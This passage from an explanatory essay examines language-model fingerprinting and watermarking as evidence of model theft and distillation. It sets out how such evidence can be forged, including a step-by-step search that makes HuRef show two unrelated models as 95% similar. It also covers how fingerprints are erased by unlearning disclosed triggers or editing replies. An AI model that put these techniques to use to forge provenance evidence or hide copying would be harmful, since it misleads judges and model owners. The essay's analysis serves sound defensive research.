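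The score also depends on the reference models. If none of them resembles the suspect, the protected model may be the closest match only because the others are even less similar. A dishonest accuser could choose reference models that produce this result, so the judge should choose them instead. A developer's model might also score high because it was trained on public text that the protected model generated, even if the developer stole nothing.

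### Forged prompts and crafted inputs

TRAP and TCF triggers are adversarial examples made of text. A forger can run the search that produces them on a model they don't own, and published weights give them all the access they need. The resulting prompts make that model give the required answers, although nobody trained it to do so. *iSeal* raises this objection to every fingerprint found in an already trained model.

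A time-stamp stops this forgery but not a false claim prepared before the accused model exists. TCF's results suggest that such claims are possible. Model owners who use TCF try to avoid prefixes that work on other models, but independent models still matched 31% of the triggers made for Qwen3-1.7B Base. An accuser who wanted the prefixes to transfer could include several models in the search, as Liu and colleagues did with pictures. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) make a similar point in *SELF* about FIT-Print's prescribed pattern, noting that targeted examples transfer less easily but some still do.

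Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated a forgery against HuRef, a fingerprint that compares two models' weights. The judge needs both sets of weights, so HuRef isn't a black-box method. HuRef combines each model's weights with the numerical representation of an input text to produce values that stay the same even if a thief rearranges the weights. Similarity between two models' values is evidence that one came from the other.

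The accuser in the demonstration holds Llama2-7B and wants to claim Qwen1.5-7B, an unrelated model from another company. They search for an input that makes the two look alike:

1. Start with a collection of random token sequences.
2. Run each sequence through HuRef for both models and measure the similarity.
3. Keep the sequences with the highest similarity, combine parts of them and replace some tokens at random.
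4. Repeat with the new collection.

After 100 rounds, the similarity rose from 28% to 95%. HuRef also turns its values into pictures for people to compare, and these had begun to look alike too. The accuser changed neither model, so a judge who inspected the weights would find no sign of tampering.

Zhang and colleagues call this a false claim, but it is closer to evidence forgery, since the accuser used both finished models to find the input. Requiring the accuser to have committed to the input before Qwen1.5-7B existed would rule this out. Having a judge choose ordinary text as the input would also rule it out, because the accuser could not optimise the input.

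The choice of ordinary texts can also distort the result. REEF, another fingerprint that needs access to a model's internals, compares how two models represent the same sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama2-7B with seven unrelated models and got similarities of 0.19 to 0.24 on a set of factual questions, but 0.59 to 0.68 on sentences from film reviews. They say this practically eliminates the difference between related and unrelated models. That seems too strong, because the derived models in their comparison scored at least 0.93, though not on the film reviews. An accuser could still pick the texts that give the highest similarity, so the judge should choose the texts before the test.

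Their own method, SELF, uses no input. It compares characteristic numbers of the matrices that determine which words a model attends to. On a benchmark of 65 models, it was right 99.6% of the time, although they chose the threshold that worked best on that benchmark. SELF leaves an accuser little to manipulate, but a judge can use it only if the suspect hands over the weights.

### What erases a fingerprint

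Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a trained-in pair, as the Alpaca test showed. The bigger danger is that a suspect logs the judge's prompts and trains the model to stop giving the assigned answers. In the tests for *iSeal*, unlearning a single disclosed pair quickly removed most of the older fingerprints without reducing the models' capability. The older schemes are vulnerable because they train the model on a few separate facts, or on one answer for every trigger. iSeal trains it on a general way of decoding strings, and unlearning one string did not remove the rest.

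TCF's triggers are more independent of each other. When the researchers gave an attacker half of them, fine-tuning could reduce the match rate on those to zero, but the other half still worked to some extent. These undisclosed triggers worked better when the owner spread the optimised words through the question instead of putting them all at the front. In the version with eight groups of words, the protected model still gave at least 80% of the undisclosed target answers. Spreading the words also makes the prompts look more natural and harder to filter out.

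A thief can also edit the model's replies without changing the model. Deleting a few words or replacing them with synonyms defeats a judge who looks for an exact sentence, so *iSeal* relies on similarity and error correction. A multiple-choice answer leaves less to edit, but a thief who recognises the prompt can return a different letter.

### The accusations of 2026

The largest current disputes concern distillation, or model extraction. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models (Defense One, 2026).

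In April, a US House committee advanced a bill that would require official assessments of such extraction and a public list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A government needs good evidence that a company's model came from someone else's before it lists and punishes that company.

In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the most detailed accusation of model copying so far. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories that Anthropic had named, and puts the total taken at billions of tokens from millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. For several of the companies, it lists which American models they allegedly copied, roughly when, and for what abilities.

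The advisory's evidence is mostly about how the companies got access. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises it as groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, resellers that hide where requests come from, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax reportedly redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Neither the advisory's executive summary nor SecureWorld's account of the evidence mentions an ownership watermark or a fingerprint.

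Access records can be strong evidence that a company collected a model's answers, but they don't show which of its own models the company trained on them. The advisory is less reliable on that point. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. Those two American models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1. The mistake doesn't disprove the accusation, but a test linking a particular model to its source would be valuable.

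### Does any mark survive distillation?

Most of the methods above would probably fail this test. Several of the accused companies publish their weights, so a judge could use HuRef or SELF, but a student model trained from its own starting point contains none of the teacher's weights. A secret prompt and answer pair is also unlikely to carry over, because the student trains only on replies to ordinary prompts. Abstract images likewise did not carry over when thieves extracted classifiers.

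TCF has a better chance because its triggers rely on how the model already behaves. The researchers tested this with Mistral-7B as the teacher and Llama-2-7B, from a different developer, as the student. They asked the teacher ordinary multiple-choice questions and trained the student on 2,472 of its answers. The student's accuracy on a separate test rose from 53% to 69%, and its agreement with the teacher rose from 49% to 68%. Its AUC rose from 0.31 to 0.88 under TCF and stayed at 0.50 under TRAP. Under the other two methods compared, ProFLingo and ZeroPrint, it fell to 0 and 0.25.

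This is encouraging, but it's a small experiment with one student. TCF's main tests used eight independent models for Mistral. If this test did too, an AUC of 0.88 means that the student scored higher than about seven of them, so any threshold low enough to flag the student would also have flagged at least one independent model. The training questions were also multiple-choice, like the triggers, whereas the companies in the advisory allegedly collected reasoning, code and conversations. Their students may also have learned from several teachers at once, and 20 multiple-choice questions might not identify Claude or GPT-5 in such a mixture.

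For now, American developers seem to put more effort into preventing distillation than into proving it afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly changing the replies to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful to them. A provider could also use these changes as a watermark, as *DAWN* does for classifiers. It would first time-stamp a commitment to the secret key that selects the changes. If the distiller trained on those replies, the provider could later test the distiller's model for the same changes. The provider would have to choose changes that don't harm honest customers whom it wrongly suspects, and show that the changes survive training on billions of other tokens.
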